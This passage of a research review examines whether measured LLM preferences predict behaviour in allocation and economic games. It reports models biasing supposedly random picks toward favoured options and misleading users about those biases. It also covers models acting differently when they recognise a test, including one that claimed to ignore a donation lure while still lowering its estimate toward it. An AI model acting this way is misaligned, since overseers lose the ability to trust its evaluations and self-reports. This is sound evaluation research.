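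*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's preferences can influence its choices even when the user asks it to set them aside. Models scored 100 leisure activities, then were asked in new conversations to pick one of two completely at random for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model picked it was 0.82. When the model could use a clock as a source of randomness, it still favoured activities it had scored highly (a correlation of 0.53), often by deciding how to interpret the time only after seeing it. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model had a coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation.

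Two Claude models showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting. Betley and colleagues also can't rule out that the models were picking what they thought would be good for the friends, because the two sets of scores were highly correlated. In a more exploratory test, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which conflicts with Zhou and Ackerman's result.

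These experiments suggest that a measured preference has most influence where the model has discretion and no answer is clearly wrong, as in advice or a tie-break, and little influence where the task has its own standard of quality. Allocation decisions are mostly of the first kind, so a fitted ranking of recipients may be a fair guide to whom a model will favour, even if it does not predict how hard the model will work for them.

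### Models that recognise a test

A model may choose differently when it notices that it is in an experiment. Suppose a model gives away 50 dollars when it recognises a dictator game and 10 when it doesn't, and it recognises 90 percent of the test prompts. It gives 46 dollars on average in the laboratory and 10 in real use. A larger sample would make the laboratory estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10.

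Nobody seems to have measured how much a model's recognition that it is being tested changes a welfare weight. Slama and colleagues mention such recognition as a limitation and say it is unclear how it would affect their results. Evidence from 2026 on other kinds of behaviour is suggestive. Betley and colleagues note that recent Claude model cards, in which Anthropic describes its own tests, report high honesty overall, with exceptions related to models' awareness of being evaluated. Yet the same models misled users about their biases in most of Betley and colleagues' new tests. The good results on Anthropic's tests didn't carry over to unfamiliar ones, although recognition may not be the reason.

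A model can also notice a test and still be influenced by it. Betley and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that an estimate of at most 40 million would send a donation to a good cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model called the donation offer an attempt to manipulate its answer and decided to ignore it. It then lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, then to 41 million and finally to 36 million.

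In allocation tasks, a model may recognise a well-known game and act more generously than it otherwise would. That would fit the generous answers in the elicitation tasks, but not the public goods game, which is just as famous and in which the models kept their tokens. Recognition could still explain both results if a model treats the dictator game as a test of character and the public goods game as a test of strategic skill, and tries to do well on both. This seems plausible, and if it's right, neither result would reliably predict what the model does with a real budget.

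Changing the payoffs of a famous game can at least show whether a model's choices follow them. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a version of the ultimatum game in which the responder receives 40 points for rejecting an offer, instead of nothing. A responder that repeats how people usually play accepts an offer of 37, while one that follows the payoffs rejects it. Every model receives the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each. This can identify a model that repeats familiar play, but not one that follows the payoffs carefully because the task looks like a test. To address that, researchers would have to place the allocation inside ordinary work, such as a spreadsheet of requests for a shared budget.

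### Why the predictions fail

The most pessimistic explanation for failed predictions is that the models have no general preference, only habits in how they answer a certain kind of question. Zhou and Ackerman's result fits this explanation well, but the results on donation advice and biased random picks don't, because in both cases a preference measured in one conversation predicted what the model did in another with a different request.

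Alternatively, the models may misunderstand the games, or researchers may misunderstand how the models play them. This is a serious possibility in Li and Shirado's public goods game, since nobody knows what the models expected the other players to do. It is less likely for Abels and colleagues, who told the models the partner's rule and found the same gap in the last round. Models instructed to be altruistic also acted altruistically in the games, which is further evidence against this explanation. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested correctly answered more than 97 percent of the questions about the rules of a related game.

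Abels and colleagues' description of the games could still be wrong, because they used a single wording for each game and their utility function has no term for conventions such as sharing a windfall.

A context-specific preference best explains the default gap. The recipient in a dictator game has no say and depends entirely on the chooser, whereas the partner in the other games receives its own tokens every round and decides how to use them. A model that has learned to share with dependants and compete with equals would produce both results. Some models show a similar dependence on context when they give away half when playing for themselves but almost nothing when advising someone else. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also found context-specific preferences in which sources models favour when they recommend reading.

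This explanation is weak because "it depends on the context" fits any result after the fact. It becomes a testable theory only when someone specifies in advance which contexts count as similar. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about questionnaires in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Earlier studies found that models' self-reports don't match their behaviour, but those studies measured broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviour weakly even in people, and the contexts of the self-reports and the behaviour were poorly matched. Asking models whether they intend to do a specific thing is a fairer test.

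A sharper test of welfare weights would present the same payoffs in two ways, once as a dictator's menu and once as the last round of a public goods game with a known partner. If the model chose the same outcome both times, the gap that Abels and colleagues found would have to come from something else that differs between their tasks and games, such as the range of prices. If it chose to give when shown the menu but kept its tokens in the game, no utility function over payoffs alone could describe its choices, and a welfare weight would have to be reported with the kind of situation it applies to.
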